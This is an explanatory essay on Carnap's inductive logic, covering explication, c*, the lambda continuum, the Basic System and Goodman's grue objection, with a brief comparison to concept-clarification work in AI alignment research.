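# Carnap's inductive logic and the risk of formalizing a concept too early

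## What Carnap was trying to define

Carnap's inductive logic was an attempt to measure numerically how strongly a given body of evidence supports a hypothesis. Rudolf Carnap (1891–1970), a German-born philosopher who moved to the United States in 1935, was already famous for other work when he began it in 1942, and he continued until he died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rudolf Carnap* describes him as perhaps the leading philosophical representative of logical empiricism, a movement whose members wanted philosophy to meet the standards of logic and the natural sciences.

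Carnap wanted rules that would fix how likely a conclusion is when it goes beyond the evidence for it. In *Inductive Logic and Science*, a 1951 talk, he gave the examples of a meteorologist forecasting tomorrow's weather and a historian guessing at the motive behind something Abraham Lincoln did. Neither can prove the conclusion, but both would say that the evidence makes it more or less likely. People had reasoned deductively long before Aristotle wrote down rules for deduction, and the rules helped them do it knowingly and with fewer mistakes. Carnap meant inductive logic to do the same for the reasoning from evidence that people already did.

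Carnap wanted inductive logic to measure the support for a hypothesis once somebody had proposed it. He left the search for hypotheses to intuition and good luck. The scientist would also still have to make the final choice, and Carnap compared the degree of support to a good map, which helps a tourist who still has to decide where to go. The degree of support could be used in practical decisions. For each investment, an investor could multiply the gain from each possible outcome by the degree of support for that outcome, add up the results, and then pick the investment with the highest total. In 1951 Carnap had rules only for a very simple language, one that can describe things as having or lacking properties but cannot express measurements. The rules had yet to be extended to the whole language of science.

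### Explication

Scientists say that data "support" or "confirm" a theory without giving those words a very exact meaning. Carnap's method for such words was explication, which means replacing a vague concept with an exact one that can be used in its place for stated purposes. He called the vague concept the explicandum and the exact one the explicatum. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, trace his first explicit discussion of the method to a paper of 1945. His fullest account is in the first chapter of *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), where he describes the method in preparation for explicating "degree of confirmation".

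Carnap asked that informal explanation make the explicandum "at least practically clear" before any formula is proposed, because two people who use the same inexact word may mean different things by it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* lists ways he had in mind to do this, such as separating a word's meanings and giving examples and counterexamples. For instance, someone explicating "true" would say early on that they don't mean the sense used in "a true democracy".

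The explicatum then has four criteria to meet: similarity to the explicandum, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. For similarity, *Carnap on concept determination* (Justus 2011) explains, Carnap asked only that people could use the new concept in most of the cases where they had used the old one. This is weaker than the demand of Bertrand Russell and G. E. Moore that an analysis mean the same as the thing it analyses. Exactness means explicit rules of use, ideally rules that tie the concept into a wider system of scientific concepts, although Carnap later said that the explicatum need only be more precise than what it replaces. A fruitful concept allows many general statements, which are empirical laws if the concept is empirical and theorems if it is logical. Carnap never said how to count these statements, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that trivial rewording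 can multiply them without end. Simplicity mattered to him only for choosing between candidates that did about equally well on the other three criteria.

These criteria can conflict, and Carnap was willing to sacrifice a good deal of similarity for fruitfulness. His example was the everyday word "fish," which once covered more or less any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists found that such animals have little else in common, while cold-blooded water-dwelling vertebrates with lifelong gills share many properties. So they defined a new concept, *Piscis*, which covers only these vertebrates and excludes whales.

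Of Carnap's examples, warmth is the closest to what he wanted for evidence. He supposed that people first had only words that sort things, such as "hot" and "cold", then words that compare them, such as "warmer", and that a number, temperature, came only with science. Justus finds the evidence for this early history scant, but notes that detailed later work on the origins of the temperature concept fits it remarkably well. Temperature does not always match the older words. Someone with a fever may find a room colder than yesterday although the thermometer reads the same, and Carnap observed that in such cases we have grown used to following the scientific concept rather than the older one. He wanted confirmation to develop in the same way, from "this evidence confirms the hypothesis", to "this evidence confirms it more than that evidence does", to "this evidence confirms it to degree 3/4".

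Carnap allowed that some psychological concepts might have no adequate numerical explicatum, in which case it would be better to look for a comparative one. Some of his contemporaries suspected that this was true of confirmation itself, and that in general one can only rank evidence as stronger or weaker. In *On Inductive Logic*, Carnap (1945) mentioned their view without settling whether it was right. He defined a purely comparative concept of confirmation in the same paper, then went on to define the numerical one.

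The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap's method in 1963 on the grounds that replacing a concept does not answer the original question. To offer exact scientific concepts to someone puzzled by everyday ones, he wrote, is "to change the subject". Carnap replied, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, that the puzzle often comes from the vagueness of the everyday words, and that a more precise language can show that there was no real problem. Dutilh Novaes and Reck think that a tension remains between similarity and fruitfulness, because a definition very close to the old concept adds little to it, while one that adds a lot may no longer be about the same thing. This matters in practice for inductive logic, since a scientist who asks whether the data support a theory may get no help from a related quantity, even one with attractive theorems.

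### Two concepts of probability

Carnap set out to explicate one sense of the word "probability", and he first had to separate it from another. In *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, Carnap (1955) remarked that practically any scientist will say the word has a single scientific meaning, but when asked to state it, most describe the probability of mathematical statistics and a minority describe something that is not statistical at all. He had named the two concepts in 1945. Probability1 is the degree to which a body of evidence confirms a hypothesis, and he took it to be a logical relation between two sentences. Probability2 is the long-run relative frequency of a property, which is an empirical matter. John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys had written about probability1, Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach about probability2, and they had treated each other as rivals. Carnap thought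 the controversy futile because science needs both concepts.

A die shows what probability2 is like. Suppose that the probability of throwing an ace with some particular die is 0.158, slightly under the 1/6 of a fair one. In his 1951 talk Carnap called that figure a physical characteristic of the die, on a par with its mass or its temperature. The frequency of aces in a long series of throws is then a symptom of it, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a symptom of temperature. (This is already a little different from 1945, when he had said that probability2 simply is the frequency.)

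"The probability that it will rain tomorrow is 1/5" is incomplete as a statement of probability1 because it does not mention the evidence. Carnap argued that once somebody adds "given these meteorological observations", observation cannot test the statement. One can recheck the observations and wait to see whether it rains, but nobody will ever see "a rain of probability 1/5". Carnap concluded that the statement belongs to logic, whereas some critics had concluded that it must be meaningless. All the empirical content is in the evidence and the hypothesis, and the probability statement only relates them, much as "E implies H" does. A logician can see that "all Martians are green and Zog is a Martian" implies "Zog is green" without knowing anything about Martians. Similarly, the evidence in a statement of probability1 need not be true.

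Carnap described probability1 as partial implication. If evidence E implies hypothesis H, then H is true in every possible case in which E is true, and the degree of confirmation is 1. If E rules H out, the degree is 0. In the terms of *On Inductive Logic*, a degree of 3/4 means that H holds in three-quarters of the range of cases in which E holds. The degree also helps determine which bets are reasonable. Someone whose evidence gives rain a probability of 1/5 would be unreasonable to bet on rain at odds higher than 1:4.

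"Three-quarters of the range" depends on a decision about how much each possible case counts, as Carnap acknowledged. The ordinary laws of probability tell people how to calculate new degrees of confirmation from ones they already have, but they do not supply any initial ones, except in special cases where the answer is 0 or 1. For probability2, experiments such as throwing a die repeatedly can supply the initial values. No experiment or instrument can measure probability1, so the logic itself has to supply the weights.

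Statements about probability1 are true or false by logic alone only within a framework, which is a language together with its rules, including rules for weighing evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that if the framework determines a unique confirmation function (a function giving a number for how strongly evidence E supports hypothesis H), then the framework's rules make any statement of the form "E confirms H to degree *r*" either true or false. Whether to adopt that framework is a separate question, and Carnap changed his mind about how to answer it.

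### The project from 1942 to 1980

Carnap made the work public in two papers in 1945. "The Two Concepts of Probability" distinguished probability1 from probability2, and "On Inductive Logic" sketched the system. The book he promised in the second paper, *Logical Foundations of Probability*, appeared in 1950. Most of it concerns what holds for large classes of confirmation functions, and Carnap singled out one of them, which he called c*, only in an appendix. *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) then set out infinitely many methods and compared choosing one to choosing a tool. A person dissatisfied with an inductive method could change it as he would change a saw or an automobile. Carnap later retreated from this view and wanted the choice to rest more on principle and less on how well a method had served its user so far.

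Carnap's last system, "A Basic System of Inductive Logic", was published after his death in two parts, in 1971 and 1980, edited by his former student Richard Jeffrey. It added ways to represent how similar two properties are, such as two colours. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had by then spent two decades enlarging the class of functions he would accept as adequate.

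### Formalizing too early

Premature formalization means fixing an exact definition before the informal concept is clear enough for anyone to tell whether the definition is right. Philosophers who have studied Carnap's project disagree about whether he did this. He held that an inexact concept has no single correct explicatum, so for him a definition can be right only in the sense that it does the jobs people wanted the old concept for. Those jobs have to be identified during the initial informal clarification, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap gave little explicit attention to that step. In the preface to the 1962 edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*, he conceded that parts of the first edition had not properly distinguished evidence that makes a hypothesis probable from evidence that makes it more probable than before, both of which "confirms" can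 mean.

In Carnap's defence, French (2015) argues in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering* that he wanted an inductive logic that was good enough, as an engineer would, rather than the one correct logic, and that he expected to improve on it. Carnap's own words fit this reading. In 1950 he wrote that c* might turn out to be inadequate and that someone might find a better explicatum. In 1966, in a passage that French quotes, he called the rules of inductive logic tentative and liable to replacement. If people treat a definition this way, writing it early does little harm and may even be a quick way to discover what was unclear. But this defence requires some way to notice that the definition is failing, and with probability1 it is hard to say what that would be.

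AI alignment researchers face the same choice about when to write a definition. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that this is difficult partly because a model can do well in training and then act unsafely in a different setting. Some of the field's central terms are about as vague as "supports" was in 1942, because people say that a system is optimizing hard, or that it has goals, without an agreed way to tell. Alignment researchers use the word "deconfusion" for work that makes a muddled concept clear enough to reason with. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, popularized the word in 2018. *Deconfusion*, a page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this work appears, quotes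 his description of it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now think about clearly. Alignment researchers have not got that far with their own concepts, and *The Plan* (2025), a current research programme, still begins with sorting out "fundamental confusions about agency and abstraction". An exact definition of having a goal would let researchers prove theorems and take measurements, but if they write it before they can say what it should capture, those results may be about something else.

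## How the system turned evidence into numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates Carnap's system with a world of four individuals, a, b, c and d, and a language with a single predicate, B. Suppose the individuals are birds and B means "is blue". Somebody has looked at a, b and c, found that all three are blue, and wants to know how strongly this supports the hypothesis that d is blue.

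### State descriptions and structure descriptions

A state description is a complete statement of which individuals have which properties. Here it lists, for each of the four birds, whether that bird is blue, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 state descriptions. These are the possible cases that Carnap wanted to weigh. In his 1945 paper Carnap gave each of them a positive number, its weight, and made the weights add up to 1. The weight of any other sentence is the total weight of the state descriptions in which that sentence is true. If m stands for weight, the degree to which evidence E confirms hypothesis H is

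$$c(H,E)=\frac{m(E \text{ and } H)}{m(E)}$$

which is the share of E's weight that lies in cases where H is true too.

"Birds a, b and c are blue" is true in only two of the sixteen state descriptions, the one where all four birds are blue and the one where only d is not. If these have weights x and y, the evidence confirms "d is blue" to degree x/(x + y), which depends only on the ratio of x to y.

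Carnap also grouped the state descriptions into structure descriptions. Each structure description contains all the state descriptions that differ only in which individual is which. "Three birds are blue and one is not" is a structure description, and it covers four state descriptions, since the bird that isn't blue could be any of the four. This world has five structure descriptions, one for each possible number of blue birds. A larger world with seven individuals and three predicates has more than two million state descriptions but only 3,432 structure descriptions.

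### What regularity and symmetry rule out

Carnap called a confirmation function regular if it gives every state description a weight above zero. This keeps people from ruling out a logical possibility before they have looked at the evidence. Suppose somebody gave the state description in which all four birds are blue a weight of zero, so that x is 0. After three blue birds, the degree of confirmation that the fourth is blue would be 0/(0 + y) = 0. More evidence can't correct this, because zero divided by any positive number is still zero. Regularity restricts the weights very little otherwise, since x and y can still be any positive numbers. Carnap called the part of the theory that rests on regularity alone "quite useless for application".

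His other requirement was symmetry: state descriptions belonging to the same structure description must have the same weight. Without it, the fact that a and b are blue could support "c is blue" more strongly than "d is blue", although the evidence mentions neither c nor d. Carnap pointed out that deductive logic already treats individuals alike. Writers on probability had also assumed symmetry without stating it. They asked how likely the next thing is to have a property, given how many of the things observed so far had it, but never which things those were.

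The British philosopher W. E. Johnson had stated this symmetry requirement in 1924. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap had read the passage and taken notes on it, but evidently forgot it by the late 1940s. Most people now call the condition exchangeability, as it is known in the work of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. Carnap required symmetry only of the initial weights, since someone who has already learned something about c and d may reasonably expect different things of them.

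Symmetry prevents predictions from using any pattern in the order in which the birds arrive. Someone who sees a hundred birds alternate between blue and not blue must make the same prediction as someone who sees the same number of each in a jumbled order. Symmetry also leaves open the weights of the five structure descriptions, so in the four-bird world, regularity and symmetry together still allow any answer strictly between 0 and 1 to the question about d.

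### Two ways of spreading the weight

Before anyone has looked, there seems to be no reason to think one state description more likely than another, so it is natural to give them all the same weight. Each then weighs 1/16, and the degree of confirmation for "d is blue" is

$$\frac{1/16}{1/16+1/16}=\frac{1}{2}$$

The probability was also 1/2 before anyone looked, so the three blue birds have made no difference. Carnap showed the same thing with 101 individuals, 100 of them observed. The probability that the last one has the property is 1/2 whether all, fifty or none of the others had it. Giving state descriptions equal weights treats the birds like tosses of a fair coin, where earlier tosses carry no information about later ones. Carnap thought that Ludwig Wittgenstein had defined probability this way in the *Tractatus*. He wrote that adopting the definition would amount to a principle "never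 to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future".

Carnap's own choice in 1945 and 1950, c\*, gives every structure description the same weight and then divides that weight equally among the state descriptions inside it. Each of the five structure descriptions weighs 1/5, which leads to these weights:

| Blue birds | Number of state descriptions | Weight of each, if all state descriptions weigh the same | Weight of each under c\* |
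|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Now x is 1/5 and y is 1/20, so the degree of confirmation for "d is blue" is

$$\frac{1/5}{1/5+1/20}=\frac{4/20}{5/20}=\frac{4}{5}$$

The same weights give a probability of 1/2 that a bird is blue before any observation, 2/3 after one blue bird and 3/4 after two. If one of the first three birds had not been blue, the probability that d is blue would have been 3/5.

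People who use c\* learn from experience because the weights favour uniform worlds. The state description with four blue birds weighs six times as much as any particular one with two blue birds and two that are not blue. Philosophers had often tried to justify learning from experience by a principle that nature is uniform, but nobody could establish that principle without relying on past experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap made the preference for uniformity part of a definition, so it needed no evidence. This avoids the circular reasoning but gives no assurance that the actual world is uniform enough for c\* to do well.

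Carnap wrote that only the consequences of the definition of c\* could justify it. He thought the reasons for symmetry compelling, but he could not argue that structure descriptions deserve equal weight because they are alike. They plainly differ, since in one, all the birds are blue, and in another, half of them are. The alternative definition, which gives equal weight to state descriptions, supports his view that consequences must decide. It is even simpler than c\* and at first looks just as plausible, and it took an exact formula and a worked example to show that it was useless. This is a reason to write a definition down early, at least when a bad one fails so visibly.

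A less welcome consequence of c\* is that a general law has zero weight in an infinite world, however many confirming instances anyone has seen. The weight of "all the birds are blue" is 1/5 in a world of four birds and 1/(n + 1) in a world of n birds, so it shrinks towards zero as n grows. In response, Carnap measured support for a law by the support for its next instance, which can come as close to 1 as one likes.

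### More than one property

With a single predicate, c\* agrees with a much older formula, the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If $s_1$ of the $s$ things observed so far have a property, Laplace's rule gives the next thing a probability of $(s_1+1)/(s+2)$ of having it. But Laplace applied the rule to any property, which leads to contradictions. Before any observations, the rule gives 1/2 to "blue and heavy", 1/2 to "blue and not heavy" and 1/2 to "not blue". The next thing must fit exactly one of these descriptions, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 3/2.

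Carnap avoided the contradiction by counting the most specific kinds of thing that a language can describe. With "blue" and "heavy" there are four kinds: blue and heavy, blue and not heavy, heavy and not blue, and neither. He called the number of kinds that a property covers its width, so "blue" has width 2 and "blue and heavy" has width 1. If the language distinguishes k kinds and the property has width w, c\* gives the next individual a probability of

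$$\frac{s_1+w}{s+k}$$

of having the property. Before any observation, the three descriptions now get 1/4, 1/4 and 2/4, which add up to 1.

But the answer depends on the number of predicates in the language. After three blue birds out of three, c\* gives 4/5 for the next one if the language contains only "blue". If it also contains "heavy", the formula gives (3 + 2)/(3 + 4) = 5/7, even if nobody has weighed a bird. This is why it mattered that Carnap had required a language's predicates to cover every observable way individuals can differ in quality. It is hard to see how any scientist's actual language could meet that requirement, and according to French, Carnap later admitted he had always felt uneasy about it.

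### The continuum of 1952

Carnap had begun to see c\* as one choice among many before the book that presented it came out. French reports that he was working on the idea of a range of methods as early as 1947 and had a draft of *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* by the summer of 1949. It troubled him that scientists and statisticians were using incompatible methods and could not convince one another. He wanted to put the methods on a single scale so that people could compare them.

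He started from two quantities that might matter for predicting whether the next individual will be of kind i. One is the proportion of kind i among the individuals observed so far, which he called the empirical factor. The other, the logical factor, is 1/k, the share that kind i would get if the k kinds divided the probability equally. Carnap took a weighted average of the two. He weighted the empirical factor by the number of observations, a choice he made for simplicity, and gave the logical factor a weight of λ. The result is

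$$\frac{s_i+\lambda/k}{s+\lambda}$$

where $s$ is the number of individuals observed so far, $s_i$ is the number of those that were of kind i, $k$ is the number of kinds, and λ is a number from 0 upwards that the user chooses. In effect, λ is a stock of imaginary observations, spread evenly over all the kinds, which real observations gradually outweigh. A large λ therefore means slow learning.

The birds are of two kinds, blue and not blue, so k = 2. The table below gives the probability that the next bird is blue after three blue birds out of three. The last column gives the probability after thirty blue birds out of thirty.

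| λ | Calculation after three blue birds | Result | After thirty blue birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3 + 0)/(3 + 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 4/5 | 31/32, about 0.97 |
| 10 | (3 + 5)/(3 + 10) | 8/13, about 0.62 | 35/40, about 0.88 |
| increasing without limit | approaches 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

At λ = 0 the prediction is the observed frequency, a rule that Hans Reichenbach called the straight rule. It makes someone who has seen three blue birds certain that the next will be blue, which Carnap had already found hard to accept in 1945. It also breaks regularity, because as λ shrinks towards 0 nearly all the weight moves to the two state descriptions in which the birds are all alike, and at 0 the other fourteen have none. The method at the opposite end of the scale gives every state description equal weight, so observations never change its predictions. Carnap treated both ends as limiting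 cases.

The function c\* is the case where λ equals k. With one predicate λ is 2, with two it is 4, and with three it is 8, so a person who uses c\* learns more slowly when the language has more predicates. In the continuum, users could choose whether to let λ vary with k or keep it constant. If they keep it at 2, adding "heavy" to the language no longer affects the prediction about blue birds, which stays at 4/5.

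All the methods in the continuum also assume that the probability that the next observation will be of a given kind depends on the evidence only through the number of observations of that kind and the total number of observations. French illustrates the system with an urn from which somebody has drawn one red ball, one green ball and four blue ones. The probability that the next ball is blue is (4 + λ/3)/(6 + λ), which is 5/9 if λ is 3. It would be the same if both of the other balls had been red.

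### Which λ makes the smallest errors

Once the methods were on a scale, Carnap could ask which of them works best. As French explains, he imagined a large world for which somebody already has the complete state description, and so knows the true proportion $r_i$ of each kind. He then supposed that people use each value of λ to estimate those proportions from samples, and worked out the average squared error of the estimates. The λ with the smallest error is

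$$\lambda_{\text{best}}=\frac{1-\sum r_i^2}{\sum r_i^2-1/k}$$

The sum of the squared proportions measures how uniform the world is. It equals 1 if everything is of the same kind and falls to 1/k if the k kinds are equally common. The formula does not include the sample size.

With two kinds, the best λ is 0 in a world where all the birds are blue, about 0.56 if 90% are blue, and 24 if 60% are. It grows without limit as the proportion approaches one half. For samples of ten from the 60% world, the average squared error is 0.024 with λ = 0 and about 0.007 with λ = 24. For samples of the same size from the 90% world, λ = 24 gives an average squared error of about 0.08, roughly nine times that of the best λ. The value that goes with c\* for a single predicate, λ = 2, is best only if the proportions are about 79% and 21%.

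Carnap used the result to criticize a preference, common among statisticians of his time, for unbiased estimates, which are correct on average over all possible samples. The only unbiased method in the continuum is the straight rule, λ = 0. But the best λ is greater than 0 in every world that is not perfectly uniform, so in each of those worlds some biased method has smaller errors. Carnap knew of no good reason for the statisticians' preference.

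Nobody can use the formula to choose a method in practice, because it requires the true proportions, which are what the method is supposed to estimate. People could compare how well different methods have done so far, but they would need an inductive method to infer anything about future errors from that record. French notes that Carnap therefore made no claim about which λ is best in the actual world. Carnap had defined exactly what makes an inductive method poor, but he had not given its users a neutral way to find out whether theirs was.

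### Choosing a method as one chooses a tool

Carnap compared an inductive method with a saw or an automobile in this part of his work. In the passages that French quotes, he held that a choice of λ can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not true or false. A person who has used a method for some time might consider how often its predictions came true, how large the errors were, how simple the calculations are, and perhaps even how elegant the rules look. Carnap wrote that "life is a process of never ending adjustment," and someone who feels that the method gives observed frequencies too little influence can move to a smaller λ.

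Carnap meant a person who adopted an inductive method to use it for every hypothesis, estimate and practical decision, and to change it only as a whole, rather than pick a new λ for each problem. This makes the choice more serious than picking a saw from a toolbox. It is also harder to check. A carpenter can measure a cut with a ruler, without relying on the saw, but people who use an inductive method have no independent way to measure its future errors, and different methods may disagree about how much weight to give a good past record.

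### The Basic System

Most discussions of Carnap's inductive logic stop at 1952. The philosopher Maher (2010), in *Explication of Inductive Probability*, considers the later versions much better and sets out a simple case of the last one, the Basic System. It starts from a family of properties of a single type, such as the colours, chosen so that everything has exactly one of them. It keeps regularity and symmetry, and adds the requirement that seeing one thing with a property must raise the probability that another thing has it. The resulting formula is

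$$\frac{s_i+\lambda\gamma_i}{s+\lambda}$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the probability that something has property i before there is any evidence. In 1952 this starting weight had to be 1/k for every kind, but now the weights can differ as long as they add up to 1. In Maher's example, a property has a starting weight of 1/4, λ is 2, and one of the three individuals observed so far has the property. The probability that the next one has it is (1 + 2/4)/(3 + 2) = 3/10.

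To find the starting weights, Carnap proposed measuring how much of an attribute space each property takes up. An attribute space is a geometrical arrangement of all the most specific properties of one type. Colours, for instance, can form a cube whose axes are the amounts of red, green and blue. The colours people call "red" fill a region around one corner. If that region is 1/20 of the cube, the starting weight of red is 1/20. If λ = 2 and all three things observed so far are red, the probability that the next is red is then (3 + 0.1)/5 = 0.62. It would be 4/5 if "red" and "not red" had started with equal weights.

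Basing each colour's starting weight on its share of the colour cube avoided a problem with equal weights. If a language has only the words "red", "blue" and "other", equal weights give red 1/3. If somebody splits "other" into nine colours, red drops to 1/11, although nothing about red things has changed. Red's share of the colour cube stays the same however many names people give to the rest of it. The restriction to a single type of property also kept out artificial predicates such as Nelson Goodman's "grue", which combines colour with time.

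But colours can also form other spaces, including one Carnap described that is not a cube, and red may take up a different share of each. Maher expects any natural space to give acceptable starting weights. If one does not, he would choose another that better fits people's vague judgment of how probable the property is. This is a reasonable way to improve an explication, but people still need the vague judgment to choose between exact definitions, so the formula cannot replace it entirely.

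Carnap chose λ in the same spirit, by working through a variety of examples. He concluded that a value much below 1 or much above 2 would give implausible answers, so he recommended either 1 or 2. Maher argues for 2. If a property takes up half of its attribute space and every long-run frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any evidence, Laplace's rule follows, and it matches Carnap's formula only if λ is 2. Both arguments rest on what seems reasonable before anything is known about the world, whereas in the error calculation of 1952 the best λ depended on what the world is like.

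### Analogy

People often reason by analogy, and the formula leaves little room for it. Suppose that red has a starting weight of 1/20 and λ is 2. If the first bird is orange, the probability that the next is red falls from 0.05 to 0.1/3, or about 0.033. It falls by the same amount if the first bird is blue. Yet orange is much closer to red than blue is, so an orange bird seems to be better evidence that there are red ones.

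As with the balls in the urn, the system assumes that a prediction about red depends only on the number of red things and the total count, so it ignores whether some colours are more alike than others. Carnap was aware of this difficulty, and according to Maher he considered the assumption suitable only where such differences in similarity are insignificant. For cases where they matter, his Basic System included measures of similarity, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a further set of parameters, written η (eta). He had earlier worked with the mathematician John Kemeny on a related problem, in which things differ in more than one way at once, such as balls that have different colours and are either translucent or opaque.

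Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, finds that the Basic System can express analogy only to a limited degree. The philosopher Brian Skyrms later proposed averaging several of Carnap's methods, so that when a wheel of fortune stops at one place, nearby places become more likely too. Huttegger shows that symmetry makes this effect fade as observations accumulate. For similarity to have a lasting influence, a system must also give up symmetry, the requirement Carnap had thought hardest to doubt. Other philosophers have built systems without symmetry, but Huttegger finds them somewhat ad hoc because it isn't clear what they assume about the world instead.

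### From one function to many

Huttegger puts Carnap's successive systems into a single formula, in which every property starts with some number of imaginary observations. In c\*, the 1950 system, that number was 1 for each property. In the 1952 continuum it could be any positive number, but had to be the same for every property. In the Basic System it could differ between properties. For a language with eleven colours, the user has nothing to choose in c\* and one number, λ, to choose in the continuum. The Basic System has λ and ten independent starting weights, plus 55 more numbers if it includes a similarity for each pair of colours.

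This was the reverse of what Carnap had planned. In 1950, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had described his task as "narrowing the class of c-functions and finally selecting one of them". Each enlargement accommodated a judgment about evidence that the earlier formula could not, such as that red is a narrower property than "not red", or that orange is more like red than blue is. Carnap intended the geometry of the colour space to supply most of the new numbers, so that people could not set them all as they pleased. But somebody still had to choose the space, and the formula did not determine which one to use.

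## The view that no purely formal rule could work

All of Carnap's formulas start from a chosen language, and the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that this choice can reverse the answer. *A Query on Confirmation* (Goodman, 1946) responded to Carnap's first papers on inductive logic and to similar work by Carl Hempel, a German-born philosopher who had published his own definition of confirmation.

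Goodman imagined drawing one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE Day, and getting a red marble every time. People would expect the next day's marble to be red too. He then defined a predicate, S, that applies to a marble drawn by VE Day if it is red and to a marble drawn later if it is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are therefore S. Under the theories he was criticizing, they confirm that the hundredth marble will be S just as well as they confirm that it will be red. But the hundredth marble is drawn after VE Day, so it can be S only if it isn't red, which nobody expects.

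A predicate is projectible if its observed instances give reason to expect further instances. "Red" is projectible here and S is not. Goodman thought this was obvious and asked for a general and rigorous definition of the difference. Carnap and Hempel required the basic predicates of a language to be logically independent, so "red" and S could not both be basic in the same language. But a language with S alone met this requirement just as well as one with "red" alone. Carnap's measure of width did not help, because all basic predicates have the same width. Banning dates was not enough either, because Goodman could also define S by naming the hundredth marble as the exception.

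### Grue and bleen

Goodman gave the puzzle its famous form in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), where he replaced the marbles with emeralds. For a chosen time t, an emerald is grue if it is green and examined before t, or blue and not examined before t. The definition of bleen swaps the two colours. An emerald does not have to change colour at t to be grue or bleen. In an example from Maher, t is the year 2000, so a green emerald is grue if it was examined in 1960 but not if it was first examined in 2001.

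Suppose there are four emeralds, each either green or blue. Somebody examined three of them before t, found them green, and will examine the fourth after t. If "green" and "blue" are the basic terms, this case has the same structure as that of the four birds, and c\* gives the fourth emerald a probability of (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5 of being green.

Suppose somebody else uses "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms. The three emeralds are all grue, so the same formula gives a probability of 4/5 that the fourth is grue. Since nobody examines that emerald before t, it can be grue only if it is blue. This speaker therefore gives "the fourth emerald is green" a probability of only 1/5.

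Only two state descriptions fit the evidence, and their weights change places when the language changes:

| Colours of the four emeralds | Described with "green" and "blue" | Weight under c\* | Described with "grue" and "bleen" | Weight under c\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green, green, green, green | four green | 1/5 | three grue, one bleen | 1/20 |
| green, green, green, blue | three green, one blue | 1/20 | four grue | 1/5 |

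Both speakers obey Carnap's symmetry requirement, each in their own terms. The speaker of "green" must give equal weight to a world where only the fourth emerald is blue and a world where only the first is, because the two differ only in which emerald is blue. For the speaker of "grue", all the emeralds are alike in one of these worlds, while the other has two grue emeralds and two bleen ones, and this speaker gives the worlds weights of 1/5 and 1/30 respectively. Carnap argued that logic should treat all individuals alike, but what this requires depends on which terms are basic.

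Choosing another λ does not remove the conflict. Each speaker assigns their own prediction a probability of (3 + λ/2)/(3 + λ), which is more than 1/2 for every finite λ, so one expects a green emerald and the other a blue one. The disagreement disappears only in the limit as λ goes to infinity, where both probabilities approach 1/2 and neither speaker learns anything from the three emeralds. Keeping λ constant dealt with the extra predicate "heavy", but it does not help here because both languages distinguish two kinds of emerald and already use the same λ.

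The choice of what to count as an individual can matter just as much. In an example that Hempel constructed for Goodman's 1946 paper, a machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, most people would confidently expect two more balls that are not red and then a red one. If the individuals are single tosses, c\* gives this prediction a probability of

$$\frac{65}{98}\times\frac{66}{99}\times\frac{33}{100}\approx 0.15$$

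If each individual is instead a run of three tosses, and the basic predicate is "two balls that are not red, then a red one", then all thirty-two runs so far have had the property, so the probability that the next run has it is 33/34, or about 0.97.

Goodman thought it would be fatal to accept the reply that a good description would include everything observed, including the order of the tosses, which the toss-by-toss description left out. Suppose the ninety-six colours had come in no pattern. Somebody could treat the whole sequence as one individual and predict that the next ninety-six tosses would repeat it exactly. Under c\*, a single instance gives this prediction a probability of 2/3. If the description also included the date of each toss, nothing could ever repeat. People evidently project some patterns and ignore others, but Goodman knew of nobody who had worked out how they choose.

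### Carnap's restrictions on the language

Carnap replied in 1947 that his inductive logic applied only to languages of a certain kind. *Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis on Metaphysics* (MacBride 2021) sets out the conditions. The basic predicates had to be independent and stand for simple properties, which cannot be analysed further. The language also had to be able to express every purely qualitative property, meaning one that is observable and can be described without naming a particular thing, place or time. Carnap counted a particular shade of blue as simple, but "dog", "milk" and "electrically charged" as complex, so these had to be analysed before any formula was applied. He also counted Goodman's S as complex, and insisted that it would be even if English had a single word for it.

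Carnap then tentatively proposed that all purely qualitative properties are projectible and that purely positional ones, such as being at position 23, are not. S and grue are mixed, since they combine a colour with a particular time, and he was "inclined to believe" that mixed properties are not projectible either. This gives the right answer about the emeralds, but it requires some properties to be simple in themselves, whatever language people use. Goodman replied that he could make no sense of this, because whether a property is analysable, like whether a body is in motion, depends on what one measures it against. A year later Carnap admitted to "a rather uneasy feeling" about absolute simplicity and hoped that somebody could replace it with a relative concept.

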